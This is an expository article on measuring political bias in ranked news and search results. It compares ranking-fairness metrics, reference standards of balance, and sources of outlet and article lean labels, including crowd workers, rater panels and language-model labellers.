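The polarisation scores are fairly accurate on the articles that the language model wrote. The best of 124 embedding models put 95% of them on the correct side, and the worst put 73%. Which end of the axis represents which side is arbitrary, so Ziems and colleagues used whichever match was better for each question. Random guessing would get about 64% under that rule. The axis can also pick up style instead of opinion. On a question about copyright and file-sharing, the articles for the entertainment industry contain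 more legal language, so a neutral encyclopaedia entry full of legal terms could be scored as favouring the industry. Ziems and colleagues tested a correction for this, and it barely changed the ranking of the search systems they were comparing.

DUO's main limitation is that it does not show direction. It is 1 when all the capitalist articles come first and also when all the socialist ones do. Ziems and colleagues add a sign for their behavioural test, but the sign refers to one side of one question. Someone who knows which side is left and which is right has to convert it, as with the conversion from stance to lean.

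DUO also doesn't measure the effect of selecting the articles, because it compares a list only with other orders of the same articles. A list of five socialist articles and one capitalist article scores a perfect 0 if the capitalist one is first or second. A list of six socialist articles has no meaningful score, since every order is equally varied. DUO also requires a shared debate question, and Apple's six stories don't have one.

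### Measures borrowed from research on fair hiring

On questions for which labels exist, DUO ranks search systems much as two older measures do. Those measures come from research on whether rankings of people, such as job applicants, treat groups fairly. Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich introduced three of them in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016). They compare the share of a "protected" group, such as women, in the top 10, top 20, top 30 and so on with its share in the whole ranking. Normalised discounted difference (rND) uses the absolute gap between the two shares:

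rND = (1/Z) × the sum over i = 10, 20, 30, … of |share in top i − share overall| / log₂ i

Z is the largest value the sum can take for that number of items and that group size, so the result should run from 0 (fair) to 1 (as unfair as possible). Normalised discounted ratio (rRD) replaces the shares with the ratio of protected to unprotected items. Normalised discounted KL-divergence (rKL) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) points out that only rKL can handle more than two groups, so it would suit a scale with five categories.

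An auditor could treat articles from the left as one group and articles from the right as the other. But Yang and Stoyanovich tested rND on rankings of 1,000 items, and their measures fail on a list of ten news articles if they are calculated in steps of ten. The only cut-off is then the whole list, where the gap is zero whatever order the articles are in. The auditor therefore has to check every rank, as Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020) do in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*.

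That creates the problem Gezici and colleagues describe for rND. If half the articles come from each side, the share of left articles in the top 1 is either 0% or 100%, and both are 50 points from the target. The first rank, which has the largest weight, therefore always adds the same amount to the score. A list of ten that alternates between left and right scores 0.39 on rND instead of 0. In Draws and colleagues' simulations, which used 700 items, unbiased orders averaged about 0.08. *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues, 2021) applies min-max normalisation to all three measures, which rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This removes the offset but can't recover any information from the first rank.

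The three measures also don't show which side a ranking favors. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, who worked on LinkedIn's search for job candidates, note in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) that when the target is half men and half women, a version of rKL gives the same score whichever group is under-represented. In a political audit, five left articles ranked above five right ones would get the same score as the reverse.

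Dividing by Z distorts the score when one side is small. In a list of eight left and two right articles, rND is 1 if the two right articles come first but only 0.44 if they come last. An auditor would conclude that ranking the minority side last is less than half as biased as ranking it first. Draws and colleagues found the same pattern in all three measures.

The ratio measure also fails to distinguish a top section that contains only protected items from one that contains none. It divides by the number of unprotected items, and when that number is zero, the fraction is set to 0 by convention. The fraction is also 0 when there are no protected items. Draws and colleagues found that their version of rRD could exceed its supposed maximum of 1, and they advise against using it. They recommend the difference measure for mild bias and the KL measure for severe bias in evenly split lists. They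 based this advice on lists 70 times as long as a typical page of results.

### Which properties matter for a news list

*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) checks 11 measures against 13 properties that a measure of this kind might have. The measures rND, rRD and rKL have only one of the properties, which is that their values stay within fixed limits. Exposure difference has many more of them. It adds up the position weights of each group's items, divides each total by the group's size and subtracts one result from the other.

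The table gives only those of the 13 properties that concern a news list, leaving out, for example, some that deal with how relevant each item is. The last column applies the same tests to the weighted lean minus the plain mean, using any of the three sets of weights above.

| Property | rND, rRD, rKL | Exposure difference | Weighted lean minus plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows which side the order favours | No | Yes | Yes |
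| Stays within fixed limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moves towards a side when its article swaps places with a higher one from the other side | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes more for swaps near the top | No | Yes | Yes |
| Averages out to the fair value over random orders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the same extremes for lists of any length | No | No | No |
| Has the same extremes for any mix of the two sides | No | No | No |
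| Penalises burying a side as much as promoting it | No | No | No |

The first property matters most because an audit of political lean has to report a direction. The third and fourth are the reason to weight articles by position, and the plain mean has neither. Under running averages, for example, swapping a Centre and a Lean Left article at ranks 1 and 2 changes the score of a six-article list by 0.17, but swapping them at ranks 5 and 6 changes it by only 0.03.

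The last three rows limit what auditors can compare. Lists should have the same length, and two platforms with very different mixes of left and right articles can get different order effects even if both put one side first. When a page has almost no articles from one side, the order can do little to favour or disadvantage that side. Apple's "Top Stories" had no articles from the right in October 2025, so the order could only move left articles above or below Centre and unrated ones.

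### Pages without a single order

Position weights require articles to be in a clear order, and many news pages don't have one. A carousel shows several articles side by side and hides the rest until the reader swipes. A story cluster groups articles from several outlets about one event, often with a large lead article and smaller links below it. The same page can also have different layouts on a phone and a computer.

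Suppose a page has three slots. The first holds a cluster with a Centre lead article and three Lean Left articles below it, and the other two hold one Centre article each. The running-average score is 0 if the auditor counts only the lead articles, −0.46 if the four articles in the cluster share the first slot's weight equally, and −0.50 if the auditor treats the page as a list of six articles from top to bottom. Choosing between these rules means guessing how people read clusters, so the auditor should choose before collecting data and use the same rule for every platform compared. An auditor with no evidence on reading habits can leave out position weights and report the plain average of all articles on the page (−0.50 here) alongside the average of the lead articles alone (0).

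## Balanced compared with what?

A score of zero means balance only if the reference distribution weights both sides equally. Changing the reference can reverse the direction of a list's measured lean.

Twitter search provides a real case. In December 2015, Kulshrestha and colleagues collected the top 20 results for "rep debate", a common shorthand for that month's Republican presidential debate. They classed each tweet as Democratic, neutral or Republican by the apparent politics of the account that posted it. With Democratic tweets at −1 and Republican tweets at +1, the position-weighted results averaged −0.31 over the week. (The paper uses the opposite signs.)

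| Reference | Lean of the reference | Results minus reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each side | 0 | −0.31 | Leans left |
| All tweets on Twitter | −0.30 | −0.01 | Balanced |
| All tweets containing "rep debate" | −0.40 | +0.09 | Leans right |

The reference in the middle row comes from a random sample of 1,000 tweets, so it could be off by about 0.05 either way. The other two rows would still differ in direction.

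### Equal shares for each side

Equal shares are the easiest reference to use because the auditor needs no data on what publishers wrote or what readers think, and anyone can check the result. The idea also has a loose legal precedent in the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard, though not equal time.

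Giving left and right equal shares of the list doesn't determine the centre's share, so the auditor has to set that separately.

Another difficulty is that one side may have more outlets than the other. Kawakami, Umarova and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Fairness Doctrine' lives on?*, recorded Google's "Top stories" panel throughout 2019 for searches on 30 American presidential candidates. Two thirds of the articles came from 56 outlets. The researchers placed these outlets on a scale from −1 to +1 according to who shared their links on Twitter, and called anything beyond 0.5 in either direction "far". Nine far-right outlets supplied 12.6% of all the articles and seven far-left ones supplied 4.9%, so the average far-right outlet supplied twice as many as the average far-left one. The extra far-right articles offset a larger number from the centre-left, and the panels averaged close to zero.

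Kawakami and colleagues suspect that Google deliberately sampled from both sides to look balanced. They inferred this from the results alone, which have other possible explanations. Their cut-off puts Fox News on the far right, and an outlet of that size would appear often under almost any system. Some right-wing outlets also wrote a great deal about the front-runner. The dataset contains 346 Breitbart articles about Joe Biden and only six about Bernie Sanders. And most candidates' panels still leaned slightly left.

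Whatever Google intended, giving each side an equal share can mean showing more articles from outlets that few people trust. If one side has fewer outlets, the platform has to take more articles from each of them. The Washington Examiner was the sixth most frequent source in the study's panels, but in a survey of 951 voters for the same study, its trust score among Republicans was only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

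### When the evidence is one-sided

Equal shares can also mislead readers about the facts, a problem known as false balance. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. If half the articles in a list claimed a link, readers would think experts were divided. A score of zero would then indicate a worse list. Similarly, Kawakami and colleagues cite research that blames the mainstream media for covering both candidates in the 2016 presidential election so negatively that they seemed equally flawed.

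Defenders of equal shares can reply that this objection applies only to questions that evidence can settle. Whether the state should compel parents to vaccinate their children depends partly on how someone weighs personal freedom against public health. No study can settle that, and there is no expert consensus for a balanced list to misrepresent. The same is true of much of the dispute over abortion or the right level of taxation.

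The reply is sound but limited, because many political questions mix facts and values. An auditor could apply equal shares only to the part about values, but would then have to decide which facts count as settled. Equal shares may also be wrong for disputes over values, which can have more than two sides. Even with only two sides, a view that 5% of people hold would get half the list.

The objection about false balance is also weaker for lean than for stance. An article from a right-wing outlet can report correctly that vaccines don't cause autism, so a list with equal numbers of left and right articles doesn't have to contain any false claims. Such a list creates false balance only where one side's outlets tend to get the facts wrong.

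### The articles a platform had to choose from

To measure the platform's own effect, an auditor can compare the list with the supply, meaning all the articles the platform could have shown. Kulshrestha and colleagues did this by taking the output bias (the position-weighted lean of the top 20 results) and subtracting the input bias (the average lean of all matching tweets). For the query "rep debate", the ranking bias is −0.31 − (−0.40) = +0.09.

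The study covered 25 queries from 14 to 21 December 2015, a week with a Republican debate on the 15th and a Democratic one on the 19th. Seventeen of the queries were candidates' names and eight were phrases or hashtags for the debates. The researchers saved the top 20 results every ten minutes without logging in, so that personalisation would not affect them. For the input, they recorded from Twitter's live stream every tweet containing one of the queries, more than 8.2 million tweets.

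| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Bernie Sanders | −0.55 | −0.16 | −0.71 |
| Average of 3 Democratic candidates | −0.38 | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Donald Trump | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| Ted Cruz | +0.11 | +0.37 | +0.48 |
| Chris Christie | −0.27 | +0.41 | +0.14 |
| Average of 14 Republican candidates | −0.07 | +0.18 | +0.11 |
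| Average of 4 Democratic debate queries | −0.35 | −0.10 | −0.45 |
| Average of 4 Republican debate queries | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.32 |

The input leaned Democratic for 20 of the 25 queries, which is unsurprising because Twitter as a whole leaned Democratic. Most of the strong lean in Sanders's results was already in the input. On average, the ranking moved candidates' results towards their own party. For five Republicans, including Christie, it turned a Democratic-leaning input into Republican-leaning results. The ranking shifted Christie's score by 0.41, which can't be seen from his output score of +0.14 alone.

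The ranking moved results for both parties' leading candidates, Clinton and Trump, to the left. Republicans tweeted about Clinton more than about the other Democratic candidates, so her input was almost evenly split, and the ranking made her results seven times as Democratic. Trump's input already leaned Democratic, and the ranking moved it further that way. The shifts brought Clinton's results closer to her own party but took Trump's further from his. The difference matters because people often tweet about the other side's candidate to attack them. Kulshrestha and colleagues printed five random tweets from opponents about each of them, and all ten criticised or mocked the candidate. That is a very small sample, and the lean scores don't measure whether a tweet is hostile.

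A ranking can be biased even if the algorithm takes no account of politics. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by number of retweets alone, they got similar biases for most queries. The bias for Christie was +0.40, almost the same as Twitter's +0.41. For Clinton it was −0.33, so this ranking would have favoured her party even more than Twitter's did. The ranking bias apparently came largely from which tweets were popular.

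Small changes in a query's wording also mattered. The ranking moved the results 0.26 to the left for "republican debate" but 0.09 to the right for "rep debate", although both queries refer to the same event. Because the averages in the table come from 25 queries in a single week, they could be quite different for another set of phrases.

### Rebuilding the supply from outside

Twitter was a convenient case because its live stream gave the researchers the tweets available for ranking. Auditors of news search have to reconstruct what was available from databases of published articles.

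Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, did this for Google's "Top Stories" box. They collected results for 188 search terms in November 2017 and looked up the same terms in GDELT, a system that monitors news worldwide. They labelled outlets by the politics of the Facebook users who shared their articles.

| | From the left | From the right | Unrated | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
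| Articles in Top Stories | 51.9% | 16.2% | 31.9% | 3.2 |
| Articles in GDELT | 11.0% | 4.9% | 84.2% | 2.2 |

Google's list leans heavily left compared with an equal split between left and right, but most of that lean was already in the supply of articles, as measured by GDELT. Among rated articles, the right share minus the left share is −0.53 for Google and −0.39 for GDELT, which leaves −0.14 for Google's selection. This gap is uncertain because 84% of the articles in GDELT are unrated, and their lean is unknown. Assuming Google's unrated articles split like its rated ones, the gap would disappear if 78% of GDELT's unrated articles came from the left, compared with 69% of its rated ones.

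Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, avoided some of this problem by comparing Google's News tab with a narrower supply, the national news outlets in Media Cloud, another database. The American outlets leaned slightly left and the British ones were more balanced. Google's results were further left than the supply in both countries. Restricting the supply to national outlets improves the labels but leaves out local news, which Google could also have shown. The matching is also imperfect, because Media Cloud looks for the exact words of a query while Google can return articles that use different ones.

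Some search systems find and rank documents in a single step, so there is no separate set of matching articles to use as the input. For these systems, Kulshrestha and colleagues suggest comparing two search engines on the same queries, assuming that both draw on similar material. This comparison shows which engine's results lean further left, but not how far either engine's results differ in lean from the articles available to it.

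Even a perfect record of the supply would have drawbacks as a standard of balance. If every publisher in a country supported the government, a platform that showed only pro-government articles would score zero. The supply also depends on how much each outlet publishes, so a website that produces 50 short articles a day counts ten times as much as one that produces five long ones. A side can therefore shift the reference by publishing more.

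### What people think and what they read

A third option is to match the political makeup of the population, so that if 40% of citizens are on the right, about 40% of the political articles would come from the right. This treats readers as citizens with an equal claim to representation, and it doesn't depend on how many articles each side can afford to produce.

The auditor first has to decide which population to use. On Twitter, a random sample of 1,000 users had an average lean of −0.25, so a list that matched the platform's users would have leaned clearly Democratic, while one that matched American voters might not have. The auditor then has to convert people's views into shares of articles. Surveys usually record people's party or ideology, while media raters place outlets on their own scales. A moderate voter and a Centre-rated outlet may not have the same politics, so the two sets of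 percentages aren't directly comparable. Matching the population also gives unpopular views little space, however good the arguments for them are.

A ranked list can also be compared with what readers seek out or trust. A platform can reasonably argue that it should show people the outlets they would choose for themselves. Kawakami and colleagues tested whether Google did so by comparing how often it showed the 56 outlets with how much voters trusted them. They found no significant correlation overall or among Democrats, Republicans or independents. Google showed The Hill most often, but a third of the people asked had never heard of it. The party-level trust scores are rough, because only about 85 people rated each outlet and around a quarter of the survey's participants were Republicans.

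A reference's lean also depends on whether the auditor counts outlets or readers. In the survey, 20 of the 56 outlets were trusted by Democrats but not Republicans, and only six by Republicans but not Democrats. A reference that weights these outlets equally would therefore lean heavily left. One that weights them by readership would lean less, because conservatives concentrate on fewer outlets.

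Any reference based on audiences is partly circular. Hernandes and Corsi cite figures that search engines bring in between 17% and 41% of visits to news websites, depending on the country. If Google has favoured an outlet for years, the outlet's large audience will make Google's choice look justified. (A platform can also use each user's own reading history as the reference, which raises separate problems for personalised feeds.)

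### What reach and accuracy would predict

A search engine is supposed to favour reliable and widely read sources. If most of those sources are on one side, its results will lean that way without any political preference. In 2019, The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* tried to allow for this by predicting how often each outlet should appear.

The magazine's journalists searched Google's news tab for 31 terms for each day of 2018, from a politically centrist part of Kansas and using a browser with no history, and collected 175,000 links. They then built a statistical model to predict each outlet's share of the links for a term. The model used the outlet's popularity on social media, how often it covered the topic, and several signs of accuracy: ratings from fact-checking websites, Pulitzer prizes and a poll on which sources Americans trust. The journalists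 checked whether left-wing outlets got more links than the model predicted and right-wing outlets fewer.

The Economist found no such pattern overall. Centre-left outlets such as the New York Times got the most links, but only about as many as predicted, and Fox News got more than predicted. Far-right sites mostly got few links because of their low trust scores, and so did Daily Kos, a far-left site. Some individual search terms were exceptions. The New York Times appeared more than expected in searches for "Trump", and Fox News far more than expected in searches for "crime". The Economist suggested that Google was boosting viral articles, which come from the left on Trump and from the right on crime.

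Under this reference, a score of zero means that the list matches the model's prediction, even if left and right get unequal shares. For example, if left-wing outlets get 60% of the links, right-wing outlets get 25%, and the model predicts exactly those shares, the list counts as unbiased, although its right share minus its left share is −0.35.

The method usefully avoids counting an unreliable website's low rank as bias against it, but any slant in the accuracy ratings becomes part of the reference. The Economist acknowledged that its model has a partisan bias if fact-checkers and Pulitzer judges do.

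People can also disagree about whether the criteria are fair. *Google News serves conservatives and liberals similar results but favors mainstream media* (The Conversation, 2018) reports that five outlets, including the New York Times and CNN, supplied 49% of the Google News recommendations in its data. It points out that Google favours original reporting, a large output and a large staff. These criteria aren't political, but together they put right-wing commentary sites at a disadvantage. Someone who thinks bias requires political intent will accept a model that adjusts for such criteria, while someone who cares about the effect on each side will think the adjustment removes what the model should measure.

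### Measuring the distance from any reference

Each comparison so far has reduced the reference to a single average or ratio, which hides the mix of articles behind it. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that compares the whole mix. It was designed for news recommender systems and works with any reference.

For example, four of Apple's six top stories from 6 October were Centre and two were Lean Left. The reference P here is one third each of left, centre and right.

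The first step is to turn the list into a distribution, Q, that accounts for position. Each article gets a weight of 1 divided by its rank, so the six weights are 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.17, which add up to 2.45. The two left articles are at ranks 2 and 5, so the left share is (0.50 + 0.20)/2.45 = 0.29. The centre share is 0.71 and the right share is 0.

The second step is to calculate the divergence between P and Q. The best-known kind is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which rKL also uses:

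KL(P, Q) = the sum over all categories of P × log₂(P/Q)

For Apple's list, the KL divergence is infinite because Q is 0 for the right and the formula divides by Q. A common fix is to mix a small amount of each distribution into the other, but the result then depends on the amount. Mixing in 1% gives 1.90, and 0.1% gives 3.03. Swapping P and Q also changes the divergence, which is 0.72 with the list first and the reference second.

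Vrijenhoek and colleagues therefore prefer the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It compares both distributions with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2, and averages the results:

JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

M is above 0 wherever P or Q is, so there is no division by zero. Taking the square root gives a value between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap) that is the same in both directions and behaves like an ordinary distance.

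| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (P) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Apple's list (Q) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Midpoint (M) | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Here JS is 0.22, and its square root is 0.47. Mixing in 1% or 0.1% as before hardly matters, giving 0.45 and 0.47.

The score measures distance but not direction. If Apple had shown two Lean Right articles instead of the two Lean Left ones, the score would still be 0.47, but the signed average with the same weights would change from −0.29 to +0.29. Most of the distance in this example comes from the large number of Centre articles and the absence of right ones, so the score mostly isn't about left and right.

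Like entropy, the method ignores the order of the categories. On a five-category scale with equal shares as the reference, replacing Apple's two Lean Left articles with Left ones would not change the score. An auditor of political lean should therefore report both the divergence and the signed difference from the reference.

A divergence also can't be negative, so chance differences between short lists and the reference don't cancel out. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested six recommender systems on articles and reading records from Microsoft News. One of their measures compared the politicians and parties mentioned in the top ten articles with those in all the available articles. The four systems trained on users' clicks scored between 0.12 and 0.14, while a random selection scored 0.26, the highest of the six. A random selection can therefore score well above zero, so it makes more sense to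 compare a platform's divergence with that of random lists of the same length than with zero.

The extended version of *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) links the choice of reference to models of democracy described by the media scholar Natali Helberger, but it doesn't determine which model or reference is right. A publisher that wants to encourage reasoned debate would give each viewpoint an equal share. One that wants to inform citizens about their society would show viewpoints in proportion to how common they are. One that wants to challenge the powerful would give the rarest viewpoints the most space. The same list could be close to one of these targets and far from the others.

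Vrijenhoek and colleagues also warn that their method can't detect a reference that is already skewed. They suggest using a reference from outside the platform, such as the output of competing publishers or state-funded media, or the distribution of parties in government. But with parties in government as the reference, the standard of balance would change after every election, even if the platform and the publishers changed nothing.

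## Who decides which way an article leans, and do the labels agree?

Apple's sixth story, about a windowless private jet, counted as Centre because AllSides rates the Wall Street Journal's news pages as Centre. Ad Fontes Media, however, puts the paper on the right, largely because of its opinion section, as *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Von Wald and colleagues, 2024) explains. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) scored outlets by the politics of the Twitter users who shared their articles, and placed the Journal at −0.34, on the Democratic side of a scale from −1 to +1. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read articles from ten large publishers, and found the Journal the most neutral.

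These raters looked at different parts of the paper and asked different questions, so all four results could be right. The meaning of "lean" in an audit therefore depends on which set of labels the auditor chooses.

### Panels of raters

Ad Fontes has each article read by at least three analysts, with equal numbers from the left, the centre and the right. Applicants place themselves on 18 issues, from abortion to taxes, on a scale from −2 ("decidedly to the left") to +2 ("decidedly to the right"). A total more than 10 points from zero initially puts them on the left or right, and a total less than 4 from zero makes them centrists. The analysts score an article from −42 to +42, considering the political positions it advocates, its language and what it leaves out. If their scores fall within eight points of each other, the average becomes the article's rating. Otherwise they discuss the article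 and may change their scores, and if they still can't agree, the article goes to a second panel. The final scores therefore agree more closely than the analysts' first scores did.

An outlet needs at least 15 rated articles to get a full rating, and Ad Fontes picks them mainly by how prominently the outlet displayed them. The outlet's rating is a weighted average in which articles far from zero count for more. If 80% of an outlet's articles scored 0 and the other 20% were opinion pieces at −20, the plain average would be −4, inside Ad Fontes' middle category of −6 to +6. Counting each opinion piece three times would move the average to −8.6, outside that category. (The factor of three is only an illustration, since Ad Fontes keeps its formula secret.) This weighting makes sense for warning readers about an outlet's most partisan material, but it works less well for auditing a news list, which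 may contain hardly any opinion pieces.

AllSides combines its mixed panels with blind surveys, in which members of the public rate articles without seeing which outlet published them. According to *Bias Busters* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), AllSides staff introduced themselves to the magazine's reporter by home town and political bias, and the company quizzes them regularly on their views. AllSides now earns most of its revenue from services to clients that include Newsweek, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, the owner of Politico. It has a conflict of interest because it rates some of the outlets that pay it, whether or not the conflict has ever changed a rating.

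A politically mixed panel protects against the bias of any one rater, but it still defines the centre by American politics at the time. Ad Fontes bases its categories on the policy positions of current elected officials in the United States. If both parties moved to the right on immigration, an outlet that hadn't changed its view would move to the left on the Ad Fontes chart.

### Audiences

An audience label comes from who shares or visits an article, so nobody has to read it. Green and colleagues matched 1.6 million Twitter accounts to American voter records, which included an estimate of the chance, p, that each person was a Democrat. They gave each share of an article the score

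(50 − p)/50

with p in per cent. Shares by people with a 90%, 80% and 10% chance of being Democrats score −0.8, −0.6 and +0.8, so an article with just these three shares would score −0.2. An outlet's score is the average over all the shares of its articles.

The method takes little work once the data exist, and it covers thousands of outlets, more than any panel has time to read. But where zero falls depends on who uses the platform. The average score on Twitter was −0.39, so the Wall Street Journal, at −0.34, was slightly to the right of what Twitter users typically shared, even though its score was left of zero.

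Audience labels can also reflect an outlet's reputation more than its articles. If Republicans avoid the New York Times because they consider it left-wing, it will have a left-wing audience whatever it prints. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news agency article published by both a left-wing and a right-wing outlet. A text-based measure scores the two copies the same, but an audience-based measure scores them differently.

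An article can attract a one-sided audience without being one-sided itself. Green and colleagues list the ten widely shared Wall Street Journal stories with the most Democratic audiences. All ten were ordinary news reports, not opinion pieces, about events that were good for Democrats and bad for Republicans. An audience label measures which side likes a story, and people often like accurate news about their opponents' troubles.

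### Crowd workers

Gezici and colleagues paid online workers $0.15 for each article they read and labelled by stance. They hired only workers with a good record and checked their work against articles the researchers had labelled themselves, rejecting poor work. Even among the accepted labels, two workers who read the same article agreed only 50% of the time.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for this:

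kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Gezici and colleagues report a kappa of 0.35. With observed agreement of 50%, this implies a chance agreement of about 23%, since (0.50 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23) = 0.35. Better-qualified raters might not agree much more. In an earlier study cited by Gezici and colleagues, experts judging the stance of search results reached a kappa of 0.385.

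The workers who decided which political side would answer yes to each question also had a kappa of 0.35. A mistake at this step does more damage than mislabeling one article, because it reverses the label of every pro and against article on the question. The majority vote is more reliable than any single worker's answer, but a close vote still leaves a lot of doubt.

### Language models

A language model can read every article in a list in minutes. Haider and colleagues record the homepages of large news publishers five times a day and have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label the most prominent articles. The model first writes an analysis of how far the article aligns with the views, policies or concerns of each party, then gives a score from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). The researchers withhold the publisher's identity from the model.

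To test the scores, three doctoral students in communication rated 50 of the articles. The students' ratings correlated with each other at 0.76 on average, and the model's correlated with theirs at 0.80 on average. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With only 50 articles, the difference between 0.76 and 0.80 could easily be chance, so the model agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other.

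The 50 articles were an easier test than a normal day's news. Haider and colleagues chose them to cover the whole scale evenly, and the model had placed 40 of them at least two points from the centre. Raters agree more easily on the order of articles that are far apart on the scale. The correlation would probably be lower for a front page of mostly neutral reports.

Braghieri and colleagues trained a model for the task instead of only giving it instructions. They hired two freelance raters with graduate degrees, who spent about six months scoring 3,759 articles on a seven-point scale from the title and text alone. The raters considered partisan language, political position and whether the article focused on issues that matter to one party's supporters. Their scores correlated at 0.56. In the 6% of cases where they disagreed about which way the article leaned, a research assistant read it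 and replaced the score he disagreed with, which raised the correlation to 0.72. Much of that increase was inevitable because the procedure removed the worst disagreements.

They then trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google DeepMind, on 3,033 of these articles and tested it on the other 726. Training raised the rank correlation with the raters' average from 0.50 to 0.71. The ordinary correlation was 0.76 after training, close to the highest value possible with these labels. If two raters have a correlation of r, real signal makes up 2r/(1 + r) of the variation in their average, or 0.84 when r is 0.72. The rest is the raters' error, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only √0.84, about 0.91.

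*FrIdéo* (Sobhy, 2026) found much weaker agreement on a narrower task. French newspapers often print loaded terms such as *grand remplacement* ("great replacement") only to criticise them. Sobhy wrote a set of rules to detect this from explicit signs, such as quotation marks or the word "alleged", and asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to make the same judgement for 430 uses of such terms. The kappa between the model and the rules was 0.43. After Sobhy settled the disagreements by hand, the rules scored 0.94 and the model 0.49. This comparison favours the rules, because Sobhy settled the cases by the same criteria. The model tended to consider the context even though its instructions ruled that out, which may well be the better way to judge an article's lean.

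### Do the models have a lean of their own?

A model's scores could correlate strongly with people's scores and still all be too far to one side. Suppose one rater scores five articles −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, and another scores them −1, 0, +1, +2 and +3. The correlation is 1, but the average lean of the list is 0 according to the first rater and +1 according to the second. A correlation of 0.80 with three students therefore can't rule out that GPT-4o scores every article too far to the left or right. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and the human raters may be biased. They also note that GPT-4o tends to label articles in favour of social justice movements as Democratic even when the articles neither endorse nor criticise a party.

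Repeating the ratings doesn't reveal such a shift either, because a model with a constant bias would give equally consistent scores. When Haider and colleagues ran the model five times on 50 articles, the lean scores had an average correlation of 0.99, and 35 articles got the same score every time.

Braghieri and colleagues have better evidence for their model. Both of their raters describe themselves as weakly liberal, so the model could have learned a liberal idea of the centre. But the articles it rated 0 had an average rating of −0.04 from Ad Fontes, whose panels include all three political groups, so the two methods evidently put the centre in almost the same place. That result applies only to this trained model, so an auditor who uses another one has to repeat the check. The auditor could also swap the parties and politicians in a set of articles and see whether each score changes sign.

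In Sobhy's test, the model and the rules agreed better on terms associated with the left (a kappa of 0.54) than on terms associated with the right (0.31). This shows that the model's accuracy can differ between the two sides, though not which way the model leans. The difference would not be visible in an overall agreement figure.

The auditor also has to decide how much text the model should read. Haider and colleagues labelled headlines separately and found that they leaned more Republican than the articles below them. In politics, the articles leaned slightly Democratic on average, while the headlines were close to neutral. The tone of headlines showed no similar overall shift, so Haider and colleagues suspect that editors frame headlines differently. Alternatively, the model may judge lean less well from a few words. A list's score can therefore depend on whether the auditor labels the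 headlines people see on the page or the articles they would read after clicking.

### How well do the sources agree with each other?

| Labels compared | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers with each other (Gezici and colleagues) | Stance of search results | Kappa 0.35 |
| Two hired raters, before corrections (Braghieri and colleagues) | News articles | Correlation 0.56 |
| Doctoral students with each other (Haider and colleagues) | 50 articles | Correlation 0.76 |
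| GPT-4o with the students (Haider and colleagues) | 50 articles | Correlation 0.80 |
| Trained model with the hired raters (Braghieri and colleagues) | 726 articles | Correlation 0.76 |
| Trained model with Ad Fontes (Braghieri and colleagues) | 512 articles | Correlation 0.83 |
| Trained model with an audience measure (Braghieri and colleagues) | Averages of whole outlets | Correlation 0.87 |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because kappa counts every disagreement about a category equally, while small disagreements lower a correlation less than large ones. Still, crowd workers seem less consistent than trained raters. Braghieri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which crowd workers' ratings of article slant had a correlation of only 0.23.

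The audience measure in the last row comes from a 2015 study of Facebook by Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic. An earlier version of the paper by Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025) gave almost the same results, 0.89 for outlets and 0.82 for the comparison with Ad Fontes. The outlet figure is the highest in the table partly because averaging over a whole outlet cancels out errors on single articles. It shows that very different methods put outlets in much the same order, but not that any of them labels a particular article correctly.

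### How much do articles from one outlet differ?

Outlet labels can mislead because articles from the same outlet differ in lean. Braghieri and colleagues studied 1,054,124 articles on politics and public affairs, almost all of those published in 2019 by about 100 of the most visited American news sites. They found that 70% of the variation in lean was between articles from the same outlet and only 30% was between outlets.

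Random errors in the ratings make articles from one outlet look more different than they are, which would exaggerate the 70%. To avoid this, Braghieri and colleagues used only the articles that both raters had scored, including 800 extra ones from outlets with few ratings. If the two raters' errors are independent, the variation their scores share must come from the articles themselves. Braghieri and colleagues split only that shared variation to get the 30% and 70%.

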